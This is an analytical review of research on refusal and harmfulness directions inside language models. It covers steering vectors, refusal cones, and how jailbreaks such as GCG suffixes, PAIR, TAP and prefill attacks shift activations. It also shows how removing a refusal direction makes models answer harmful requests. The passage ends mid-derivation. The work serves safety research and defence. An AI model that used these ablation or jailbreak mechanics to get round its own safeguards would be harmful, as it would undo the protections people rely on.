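Harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused help distinguish harm from refusal. At the last instruction token, the answered harmful requests mostly scored above zero, like other harmful requests, while the refused harmless requests scored below zero. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model refused.

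The harmfulness direction is the mean activation for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless prompts, taken at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the mean for refused prompts minus the mean for answered prompts, taken at the last template token. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama 3, when each was added at its best layer, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of these instructions and the refusal direction 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, so making a request look more harmful to a model doesn't guarantee a refusal.

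To show that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

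The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every input token because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so a vector that only makes "No" more likely would appear to leave the model's judgement unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction never affects the model's judgement of harm.

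### Jailbreaks that leave the harmfulness signal in place

Zhao and colleagues averaged the score $s$ over all layers, once at each token, to get a harmfulness score and a refusal score for every prompt. Among successful jailbreaks, optimised suffixes and role-play templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Rewordings that try to persuade the model sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero as well.

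A detector that flags any prompt with a positive harmfulness score shows how often the signal survives. Among prompts that had jailbroken the models, it caught 91% to 100% of those with suffixes, depending on the model. It caught all of the template prompts in the two Llama models but only 53.5% in Qwen2, and it caught 41.6% to 75% of the persuasion prompts. So some jailbreaks suppress refusal without hiding the harm, but this isn't a general rule, even for one kind of jailbreak across the three models.

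### How far harmfulness varies between topics

To compare topics, the same researchers built a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 (an angle of about 53 degrees) with those of the other categories. The corresponding figure for the refusal directions was 0.89 (about 27 degrees). Harmfulness directions differed between categories in all three models, though less in Llama 2.

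A rough model helps with reading these numbers. Suppose the vector for each topic is a common part $c$ plus a part $d_k$ specific to topic $k$, and suppose the specific parts all have length $\lVert d \rVert$ and are at right angles to $c$ and to one another. Then for any two topics

$$\cos(v_j, v_k) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2}$$

Under this model, a cosine of 0.6 means 60% of the vector's squared length is common to all topics and 40% is specific to one. At 0.89, only 11% is specific. Real topics won't fit the model exactly, and some pairs will share more than others.

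Zhao and colleagues also tested steering across topics. On harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, they subtracted harmfulness directions derived from different categories and measured how often Qwen2 then answered "No" when asked about harm. It did so every time with the direction from the same category or from adult content, but only 32% of the time with the direction from political campaigning. With the average of all the categories' directions, it answered "No" 52% of the time.

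This is the most direct evidence that a vector from one topic can fail on another, but it covers only one model and one test category, with the best layer chosen for each vector. It also measures the model's answers about harm after a vector has made the request look harmless, whereas a defender adds a vector to make the model refuse.

The detector also had trouble with new material. Its Qwen2 version, built from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, caught only 21.5% of the sexual content in a moderation dataset from OpenAI, while the Llama 2 version caught 82.3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 generalises better because its harmfulness directions are more alike. It seems at least as likely that the Llama 2 version flags too much, since it correctly passed only 35.3% of the safe messages in ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. Also, most of the texts in the moderation dataset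 aren't clear instructions, so the format changed along with the topic.

### Eleven refusal directions with much the same effect

If refusal directions are more alike than harmfulness directions, vectors built from refusals should transfer better between topics. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test so far, although it was designed to compare kinds of refusal more than topics.

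They sorted prompts from four existing collections into 11 groups. Six concern safety or content policy, including four from SorryBench: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. Four more contain requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as missing information or an ability it lacks. The last comes from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For each group, they took the difference in mean activations at a template token between 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones.

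In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosine similarities between the 11 directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has many directions. But the least similar pairs come from different reasons for declining, such as a request being harmful and a request being incomplete. Among the four SorryBench groups, which are the closest to harm topics, the similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. Directions from separate samples of the same group had average similarities of about 0.98 or more, so the differences between topics are fairly small but not just sampling noise.

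The differences between the four vectors may be larger than these figures suggest. All four groups of harmful prompts come from one collection, and the harmless prompts come from another. Any difference in style between the two collections adds the same component to all four vectors and makes them look more alike.

The steering tests used the same 200 prompts for every vector, half harmful and half harmless. At the strength reported in the main results, each of the four SorryBench vectors made Gemma refuse all 200, and the other seven vectors made it refuse nearly all. A vector built from prompts on one topic, such as hate speech, can therefore still make the model refuse requests on other topics.

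At that strength, though, no two vectors could differ in their effect, so the lower strengths are more informative. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts that Gemma refused when Joad and colleagues steered it with each of the four SorryBench vectors.

| Source of the vector | Strength 10: harmful / harmless | Strength 30: harmful / harmless | Strength 60: harmful / harmless |
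|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 94 / 22 | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| Inappropriate topics | 93 / 21 | 99 / 60 | 100 / 99 |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |

The first three vectors give nearly the same results at every strength. The vector from unqualified advice causes more over-refusal at strength 30 without improving results on harmful requests. Across all 11 vectors, over-refusal at that strength ranged from 38% to 82%, so "much the same trade-off" describes the general shape of the curves more accurately than the results at any one strength.

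The figures for the lowest strength, 10, are hard to interpret, though they look best. The researchers chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmless ones. The steered model refused only 20% to 29% of them, even though adding a refusal vector shouldn't make a model refuse less.

The similarity between vectors also has an exception in Qwen 7B. The vector from incomplete requests, which aren't a harm topic either, left refusal rates at about their unsteered level, with 50% of harmful and 47% of harmless prompts refused.

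### Different directions can do the same thing

Vectors that point in quite different directions can steer a model equally well. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first determines whether the model refuses, and the second records whether the request is about crime or hate speech. The vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) are at right angles, but adding either one raises the first number by 1, so both have the same effect on refusal.

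Cosine similarity alone therefore can't predict whether a vector will transfer. Transfer depends on whether the part that two vectors share is the part that the model's later layers use. If refusal in this example also depended on the second number, the two vectors would behave differently, as the harmfulness directions from political campaigning and adult content did.

Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. For each group, they listed the 1,000 features most strongly associated with refused rather than answered prompts. At Gemma's middle layer, any two lists had between 767 and 977 features in common. They report that 893 features appear in all 11 lists, which can't be right because every pair would then share at least 893. The pairwise overlaps are still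 high enough to support the idea of a shared part, but a list of 1,000 probably includes many features that barely distinguish the two kinds of prompt, which would inflate the overlap.

Removal experiments give further evidence that the directions for different harm topics share a part. When the researchers removed a single safety-derived direction from Gemma, the model stopped refusing any of the test prompts on hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, all of which it had refused before. It still refused 6% of the prompts asking for unqualified advice. For incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities, between 34% and 45% of refusals remained. Refusals on different harm topics seem to depend on one direction, which has less effect on refusals for other reasons.

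Directions from single groups did much worse. Removing the hate speech direction undid only 0.4% of Gemma's refusals. It undid only 0.6% of refusals on the safety-related groups, which include hate speech itself. Because the direction failed on its own topic, the 0.4% result is weak evidence of the poor transfer that Joad and colleagues describe.

According to the paper's main results, a direction built from all 11 groups undoes 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. However, the appendix lists those figures under other ways of building the direction, and gives averages of 35% to 46% for the one built from all 11 groups.

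The 11 vectors differed more clearly in the wording of the refusals they produced. The vector from requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse harmful prompts with the explanation that it is an AI. The vector from incomplete requests usually produced replies that it didn't understand. All four SorryBench vectors mostly produced refusals citing safety or ethics.

To test whether the topic or the reason for refusing matters more, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the source prompts, keeping the subject but changing the reason. They then rebuilt the vectors and steered Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26. Two other rewritings had no such effect, and three raised safety-based refusals only slightly, from 26 to between 30 and 33. They conclude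 that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but the support is modest because only one of the six rewritings gave a clear result.

### Cones of refusal directions

In those experiments, the different directions came from different prompts. But Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several refusal directions using a single pooled set of prompts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched for vectors with the right effects instead of averaging activations.

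They require two things of a refusal direction $r$. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its behaviour on harmless ones unchanged. They turn this into a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

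The first term is small when the model answers harmful requests with $r$ removed. The second is small when it refuses harmless requests with $r$ added. The third is small when removing $r$ leaves its replies to harmless requests unchanged. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, without changing the model.

A cone extends this from one vector to a whole region. It consists of every combination of some basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in which no coefficient is negative and at least one is positive:

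$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two basis vectors, (1,0) and (0,1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It contains (0.6,0.8) but not (1,−1). The cone excludes negative coefficients because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal.

The algorithm finds a cone by starting with random basis vectors and sampling random directions between them. It computes the loss for the sampled directions and the basis vectors, adjusts the basis vectors to reduce that loss, makes them perpendicular again, and repeats. Including the basis vectors in the loss matters because they form the edges of the cone, where performance tends to drop first.

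Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked badly, especially in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped significantly beyond four dimensions.

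Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. The researchers found that removing one could weaken the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore searched for directions that meet a stricter condition, where removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these directions together undid refusal more effectively than removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction. Refusal therefore seems to involve more than one mechanism.

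The cones are evidence that perpendicular directions can all control refusal on the same varied set of requests, but none of this shows that the mechanisms correspond to topics. The search used the same mixture of harmful prompts and the same target answers for every direction, so it favored directions that worked across the whole mixture.

Some directions probably suit some prompts better than others. In one experiment, the researchers sampled a few directions from Gemma's four-dimensional cone for each prompt and kept the one that undid refusal best. This worked better than randomly sampling the same number of replies with a single direction. But the advantage disappeared with more samples, and the comparison doesn't separate prompts by topic.

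### What refusal training contributes

Refusal directions may resemble one another across topics partly because developers train models to refuse in the same words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces how this could happen in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model.

The argument starts from a single training step. Suppose the model is learning to begin its refusal with token $r$. Let $w_r$ be the vector that the model uses to score that token, $W$ the matrix of such vectors for all tokens, and $p$ the model's current probabilities. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the final-layer activation is

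$$g = Wp - w_r$$

A step against the gradient would move the activation towards $w_r$. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, this vector is the same for every harmful prompt, whether the prompt concerns malware or hate speech. The actual changes in activations are less uniform, because training changes activations only through the model's weights.

Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by its stable rank. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix $M$, this is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared:

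$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank equals 1 when all the vectors lie along one line and grows as they spread out. For the matrix that records the first word of each training refusal, it is 1 divided by the share of the most common first word. The stable rank is therefore 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 4 if refusals are split evenly among four first words.

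In OLMo-2, the changes that refusal training would cause partly matched the refusal directions in the finished model. Fine-tuning on more varied openings was associated with a higher stable rank, and removing a single vector was then less effective at undoing refusal. The evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters, and Labunets claims only that varied openings can have this effect.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, preprint, September 2026) provides further evidence that training creates the refusal direction. In OLMo-3 7B, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent before chat training. The model's directions for moral content changed much less, with a similarity of 0.757.

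The same preprint suggests how varied harms could lead to one kind of refusal. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. In OLMo-3, swapping a single harm direction affected refusal almost as much as swapping the wider set of moral directions, although the wider set did affect the model's moral judgements. Refusals in Llama 3.1 8B drew on broad moral content, so this narrow route from harm to refusal isn't common to all models.

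If uniform wording helps create one dominant refusal direction, the high similarity between topics comes partly from how developers trained these models, and it could change. More varied wording would give topics separate directions only if the wording varied by topic. If developers assigned refusal openings at random, the extra directions would have nothing to do with topic. This fits the results from Joad and colleagues, whose most distant directions came from requests that models decline for different reasons and in different words.

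### Different directions, but less clearly different behaviour

The evidence supports different directions for different topics, with substantial differences for harmfulness and modest ones for refusal. The only evidence that these directions also affect the model's behaviour differently concerns judgements of harm, and it comes from one test category in one model. For refusal, vectors from four harm topics had similar effects, although mostly at strengths where the model was already refusing nearly every harmful prompt.

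Whether a vector works on a new topic therefore depends partly on which tokens its activations come from. They usually come from the template tokens, where activations mainly encode refusal, so a vector built from phishing prompts has a reasonable chance of making a model refuse a plainly worded question about nerve agents. A vector taken from the end of the instruction encodes more of its original topic and is more likely to fail on a new one.

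A straightforward experiment would settle the question, but none of these studies ran it. Researchers would build a refusal vector for each topic, set the strengths so that all the vectors cause the same small amount of over-refusal, and test each vector separately on every other topic.

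## Does a vector built against one kind of jailbreak stop another?

Two tests of steering on new jailbreak formats had nearly opposite results. In one, a defence trained on GCG suffixes removed less than half of the harm from five other attack families. In the other, a vector built from GCG suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the test, including about a dozen other types.

### Learning one attack family at a time

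Chen and colleagues ran the first test on Mistral-v2-7B, using AlphaSteer, a defence that Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2025. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that computes a separate steering vector for each activation, under a constraint meant to leave activations on harmless prompts almost unchanged. It can therefore fit its training attacks much more closely than a single difference-in-means vector could.

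The researchers trained four versions on growing sets of attack families and tested each on all six families. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores as percentages, where lower is better.

| Attacks in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot | Average on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.34 | 74.67 | 51.34 | 62.86 | 65.49 | 40.59 | – |
| GCG | 8.78 | 35.78 | 27.13 | 38.47 | 41.26 | 18.80 | 32.29 |
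| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.12 | 1.89 | 24.39 | 37.45 | 38.38 | 16.67 | 29.23 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.43 | 1.52 | 4.21 | 35.66 | 36.72 | 16.38 | 29.58 |
| All six | 8.22 | 1.84 | 3.40 | 7.77 | 7.20 | 6.75 | – |

Adding a jailbreak family to the training data mainly lowers the score for that family. Training on AutoDAN as well as GCG lowered the AutoDAN score by about 34 points, but the scores for the four families not in the training data fell by only 1 to 3 points each. Adding GPTFuzz then lowered the GPTFuzz score by 20 points and the scores for the remaining three families by less than 2.

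The averages in the last column are a little misleading because each covers a different set of attacks. PAIR, TAP and FewShot stay unseen in all three partial versions, and their average falls from 32.8 to 30.8 to 29.6. More variety in training seems to help with new attacks, but far less than training on those attacks would.

Steering trained on GCG alone transfers partly to other jailbreak families. Across the five families left out of its training, it lowers average measured harm from 59.0 to 32.3, a reduction of about 45%, compared with 86% for GCG itself. That is too little to rely on as a defence, but it is enough that Chen and colleagues go too far, for this version, in concluding that this kind of steering mostly memorises corrections for the attacks it was trained on.

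The experiment doesn't test the easiest kind of transfer, which is between similar jailbreaks. PAIR and TAP are similar, but they were added to the training data together, so the table can't show whether training on one would have stopped the other. GCG was also always added first, and starting with another family might have led to better or worse transfer. The results cover one model and one steering method, and they don't include error margins.

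The version trained on all six families also made the model refuse more harmless questions. Despite a constraint meant to protect harmless prompts, the model refused 25.6% of OR-Bench's borderline harmless questions, compared with 1.7% without steering.

### Subtracting what a jailbreak adds

The more encouraging result comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), which compared two versions of the same harmful request, one plain and one inside a jailbreak, rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. The jailbreak vector is the mean activation on the jailbroken versions minus the mean on the plain ones, taken at the end of the instruction in each model's middle layer. Because both versions contain the same request, the topic largely cancels out, and the difference mainly reflects how the jailbreak moves the activation. To defend the model, the researchers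 subtracted this vector from its activations at every token.

The study began with 25 jailbreak types and 352 harmful requests, mostly from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. Some jailbreaks are instructions to play an evil character, write a poem, or produce a Wikipedia article on the harmful subject. Payload splitting cuts the request into fragments for the model to join. The GCG suffix differed for each request. The researchers built vectors only for jailbreak types that worked, which left 12 to 14 types for each of the four models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

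For each type, they then picked 20 prompts that had jailbroken the unsteered model and hadn't been used to build that type's vector. The jailbreak success rate before steering is therefore 100% by selection. They scaled all vectors to the same length. To judge the replies, they read them and also used Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful text.

Of the 52 combinations of vector and model, 44 brought the average jailbreak success rate below 5%. The GCG vector brought it to zero in all three models for which the researchers built one. Each average includes the jailbreak type the vector was built against, but this makes little difference because each test covered about a dozen types.

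There were exceptions in the Vicuna and MPT models. In Vicuna 7B, 13.85% of the jailbreaks still worked after steering with the vector from "distractors", a fiction-like jailbreak, and 10% still worked with the vector from Wikipedia articles with a set title. With the same Wikipedia jailbreak's vector, 13.08% still worked in Vicuna 13B. In MPT 7B, 10.71% still worked with the vector from one of the evil characters. In Qwen1.5, no more than 0.42% still worked with any vector, which is one prompt in 240.

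Twenty prompts per type are enough for these broad averages but not for claims about particular pairs of attacks. Even if a vector stops all 20 prompts of one type, the true success rate of jailbreaks of that type could still be as high as about 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

As a control, the researchers steered each model with a random vector of the same length. This left 57% to 71% of the jailbreaks working, so noise alone stopped some attacks, but the jailbreak vectors clearly did more than add noise. In Qwen1.5, a random vector cut the success rate of one role-play jailbreak to 30%, mostly by making the model break off after a few words. The jailbreak vectors usually produced proper refusals instead.

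### Why one jailbreak vector can stop another

A small calculation shows how this transfer could work. Suppose jailbreak $j$ moves the activation of a plain request, $h$, by a part $c$ that all jailbreaks share and a part $d_j$ of its own. Subtracting the vector from another jailbreak, $v_i = c + d_i$, then gives

$$h + c + d_j - (c + d_i) = h + d_j - d_i$$

Subtracting the vector removes the shared part and leaves the plain request's activation plus $d_j - d_i$. If that difference has little effect on refusal, the model refuses as it did before the jailbreak. The real vectors fit this description only roughly, partly because the researchers changed their lengths.

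The jailbreak vectors do have a lot in common. In a later version of the paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) report average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 between them, depending on the model. Under the rough model used earlier for harm topics, half to two thirds of a vector's squared length is common to all the jailbreaks. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating the request into Italian (which doesn't jailbreak these models), were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

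Jailbreak vectors may be similar partly because the jailbreaks weaken the model's signal that a request is harmful. In three of the four models, the vectors pointed partly against a harmfulness direction. But removing that direction from the vectors hardly reduced their similarity, so they must have other things in common. Ball and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak weakened the harmfulness signal and how often it worked.

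The later version adds three Llama models with stronger safety training. Most of the jailbreaks hardly worked on them, so the transfer test covers only two attacks for two of the models and three for the third. The vectors again stopped attacks of other types, but this is much weaker evidence than the tests on a dozen attacks.

These success rates cover only harmful prompts, so they don't measure how many harmless requests the steered models would also refuse. The calculation above suggests they might refuse some, because subtracting $c + d_i$ also moves harmless prompts, which no jailbreak has displaced. Since $c$ helps to separate jailbroken requests that the model answers from plain ones that it refuses, subtracting it may move a harmless prompt to the refusing side.

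### Reasons the two tests might disagree

The difference in measures doesn't explain the gap. Ball and colleagues counted successes among prompts that had all worked before, while Chen and colleagues averaged StrongREJECT scores over a whole test set. Because no reply can score more than 100%, an average of 32.29% means that at least 32.29% of replies scored above zero. Compared with the unsteered model, AlphaSteer trained on GCG left about 55% of the harm from unseen attacks, while the GCG jailbreak vector left none.

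Model age is also a poor explanation. Mistral-v2-7B, Vicuna, MPT and Qwen1.5 all date from 2023 or early 2024, and all were easy to jailbreak. The few results on newer Llama models don't suggest that transfer disappears in them.

The remaining explanations are conjecture, because the two tests differ in all of these respects at once.

One difference is what the researchers contrasted. A jailbreak vector directly measures the shift in activations that a defender wants to undo. AlphaSteer learns from the attacks in its training data which activations to push towards refusal, so it may not push activations that lie elsewhere. In that case, a simple average could transfer better because it is too crude to fit the details of one attack.

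Requiring a method to leave harmless prompts alone could add to this. Such a method has to treat inputs differently, and it may also leave an unfamiliar jailbreak alone if the jailbreak's activation resembles a harmless prompt's. A fixed vector moves every input, so an unfamiliar jailbreak gets the same push as a familiar one. On this account, the jailbreak vectors did well partly because they didn't have to leave harmless prompts alone.

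Steering strength may also matter. Ball and colleagues steered so strongly that even random vectors stopped at least a third of the attacks in most of their models. Strong steering could hide real differences between vectors, as it did in Joad and colleagues' tests on Gemma.

The attacks also differ. Most of the jailbreaks in Ball and colleagues' collection leave the request intact and put other text around it, whereas PAIR and TAP reword the request. AlphaSteer trained on GCG did worst on PAIR and TAP. But it also scored 35.78% on AutoDAN, whose long prompts resemble the hand-written templates, so rewording can't be the only reason for its poor results.

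Running both methods on the same model and attacks, at strengths that cause the same over-refusal, would separate most of these explanations. If the jailbreak vectors still performed better, their contrast would explain the advantage. Otherwise, the original result would be due more to strong steering applied without regard for harmless requests.

### A steering test that counted harmless refusals

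*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a July preprint, reports refusal counts for only one attack, prefill. In a prefill attack, the attacker forces the model's reply to begin with words such as "Sure, here is". Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 plain harmful prompts in the test but only 3% of them under this attack.

Kwon tried to restore the refusals by adding a harm direction at several layers and strengths. The direction came from contrasting harmful AdvBench prompts with harmless Alpaca ones. At the best settings, the model refused 71% to 83% of the harmful prompts but also 40% to 50% of the harmless ones. Other settings made it refuse nearly everything or broke its output entirely.

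The paper's main text describes adding the vector at every token in this test, but its appendix describes adding it only at the tokens of the reply. The discrepancy matters because this choice made a large difference in a separate comparison with the layer and strength held fixed. Adding the vector only to the reply restored 48% of refusals of harmful prompts, with 12% of harmless prompts refused. Adding it at every token restored 58%, with 40% of harmless prompts refused.

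Detecting harmful prompts from the same representation worked much better than steering with it. Kwon trained a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. The probe flagged every harmful prompt under attack and none of the Alpaca prompts.

The perfect score is weak evidence that the probe detects jailbreaks in general. A prefill changes the reply but not the prompt, so the probe reads the same activation with and without the attack. The result confirms only that the probe can distinguish AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts. On XSTest, the same probe flagged 12% of the harmless prompts and gave the unsafe ones an average score of 0.49, just under its threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench. Kwon also limits the claim to attacks on the reply, because a jailbreak that rewrites the prompt changes the activation that the probe reads.

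Kwon built a second steering vector in the same paper that bears on the disagreement between AlphaSteer and the jailbreak vectors. Kwon contrasted the model's activations early in its replies to the same harmful prompts, with and without the prefill, which is similar to Ball and colleagues' contrast between jailbroken and plain versions of a request. Adding the vector to the first half of the reply restored refusal on 74% of new harmful prompts, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 12% to 18%. A random vector of the same length restored none. On a second model, Phi-3-mini, the method restored 69% of refusals.

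This gives some support to the idea that contrasting attacked requests with plain ones makes a better defensive vector. But Kwon also added this vector at different tokens from the harm direction, which could also explain the difference. The result isn't evidence of transfer between attacks, because the vector came from the same prefill attack it was tested against.

Kwon's controls also show why one random vector is a weak baseline. In another part of the study, 24 random vectors of equal length restored between 0% and 60% of refusals, averaging 14%. Testing many random vectors per model would strengthen Ball and colleagues' comparison, but it probably wouldn't change the conclusion because their best results are far from the control.

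### Passing on plain requests, failing under jailbreaks

Steering can also make jailbreaks easier, and a test on plain harmful requests may not reveal this. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) studied vectors that push in the opposite direction from a defence. These are meant to reduce over-refusal, for example when a model won't explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A developer might also want one to soften a defence that refuses too much.

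They separate a vector's efficacy, meaning whether it changes the behaviour it is supposed to change, from its specificity, meaning whether it leaves everything else alone. They divide specificity into three parts:

- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity: closely related behaviour stays the same. Here, the model should still refuse plain harmful requests.
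- Robust specificity: that related behaviour also survives a shift in the inputs, such as a jailbreak.

For any measure $m$, the effect of steering is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's, $\Delta = m(\mathcal{M}') - m(\mathcal{M})$. A vector has robust specificity if $\Delta$ stays near zero when $m$ measures refusals under attack. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks, including CAA and the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, and found that none had tested for robust specificity.

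One study compared five ways of steering in four models. To give the vectors a fair chance of preserving refusals, it included harmful requests with refusals in the source data, as examples of behaviour to keep. It also used the steering strength that best separated answers to harmless requests from answers to harmful ones. The jailbreak test put each of 25 jailbreak prompts from an existing collection before each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 combinations.

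The table shows results for difference in means before and after steering. The first results column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered. The other two give safety scores based on Llama Guard 2, where 1 is best.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
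| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

A developer who tested only plain requests would have found little or nothing wrong with three of the models, but a noticeable loss of safety in Llama 3.2 3B. Under jailbreaks, all four became clearly less safe, and Llama 3.1 8B lost half of its safety score. The paper reports losses of 35% to 55% for that model across the five methods. These percentages are relative to its starting score of 0.55, which fell by 0.19 to 0.30.

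One of the five methods makes the steering vector perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusals, to avoid disturbing them. This method usually did somewhat less damage than difference in means, but the safety score under jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25. Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern in a task unrelated to refusal, where vectors that made models rely more on the text they were given also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

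A steering vector meant to stop a model from refusing harmless questions can also make it answer jailbroken requests it used to refuse, even if it still refuses plain harmful ones. Suppose a model gives each request a score and refuses those above 2. A plain harmful request scores 5, a jailbroken one scores 2.5, and an alarming but harmless question scores 2.3, so the model refuses all three. Steering subtracts 1 from each score. The harmless question falls to 1.3 and gets an answer, as intended. The plain harmful request falls to 4 and is still refused, but the jailbroken request falls to 1.5 and the model now answers it.

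Goyal and Daumé's analysis of Qwen2.5 7B fits this account. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's activations at layer 20, harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. The plot is only suggestive, since it discards most of the dimensions. The pattern also fits the conjecture about AlphaSteer, because a defence that leaves harmless-looking activations unchanged would tend to miss some jailbreaks.

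They consider tuning the vector or its strength on jailbroken prompts, as AlphaSteer does, but warn that this may not help against new attacks. AlphaSteer's scores on unseen jailbreak families support the warning, though its vector has the opposite purpose.

Steering can weaken a model's safety even when the vector's source data contains no harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for safety losses caused by steering that a developer adds for a harmless purpose. One of the paper's vectors came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply. The other came from comparing ordinary requests with the same requests plus an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard data format.

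Both vectors worked as intended. Steering towards compliance reduced Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless test prompts from 18% to 1%, but Llama 2 7B's only from 9% to 6%. Steering towards JSON raised the share of replies that were valid JSON from 61–69%, depending on the model, to 69–81%.

The steered models also gave more harmful answers to the 400 plain HarmBench requests, unlike most of the models in Goyal and Daumé's test. The increase was larger under PAIR, TAP and a third attack that adapts in the same way. Success rates for these attacks passed 80% and in some cases came close to 99%, even though the attackers couldn't see or change the steering.

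Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the first few words of the reply. Steering towards helpful or structured openings makes the model less likely to begin with a refusal, and once it has started to answer, it tends to continue. This would explain how a vector for JSON, which has no obvious connection to safety, could weaken refusals. Their attacks also had the same chance to adapt to the steered and unsteered models, which is a more demanding test than a fixed list of 25 jailbreaks.

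## Does the vector capture harm or the wording of its source prompts?

One reason steering vectors may work poorly on jailbreaks is that they partly encode the wording of their source prompts. The difference in means includes every average difference between the two groups of prompts, and harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in style, length and vocabulary as well as in harm. Features like these, which vary along with the intended one, are called confounds.

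Common ways of building steering vectors can introduce confounds. *HARC* (2026), which couples the harmfulness and refusal directions to make models safer, computes both from 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chats, so the vectors include anything that distinguishes the two collections. Matched pairs can have the same problem. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) matches a professional email about quarterly performance with a text to a friend about the quarter, which also changes the medium and the audience. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) avoids much of this confounding by putting both versions of each prompt into one shared template.

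### A vector that is mostly phrasing

Suppose harm and phrasing each have their own direction, $u$ and $w$, both of length one and at right angles. An activation is then

$$x = c\,u + s\,w$$

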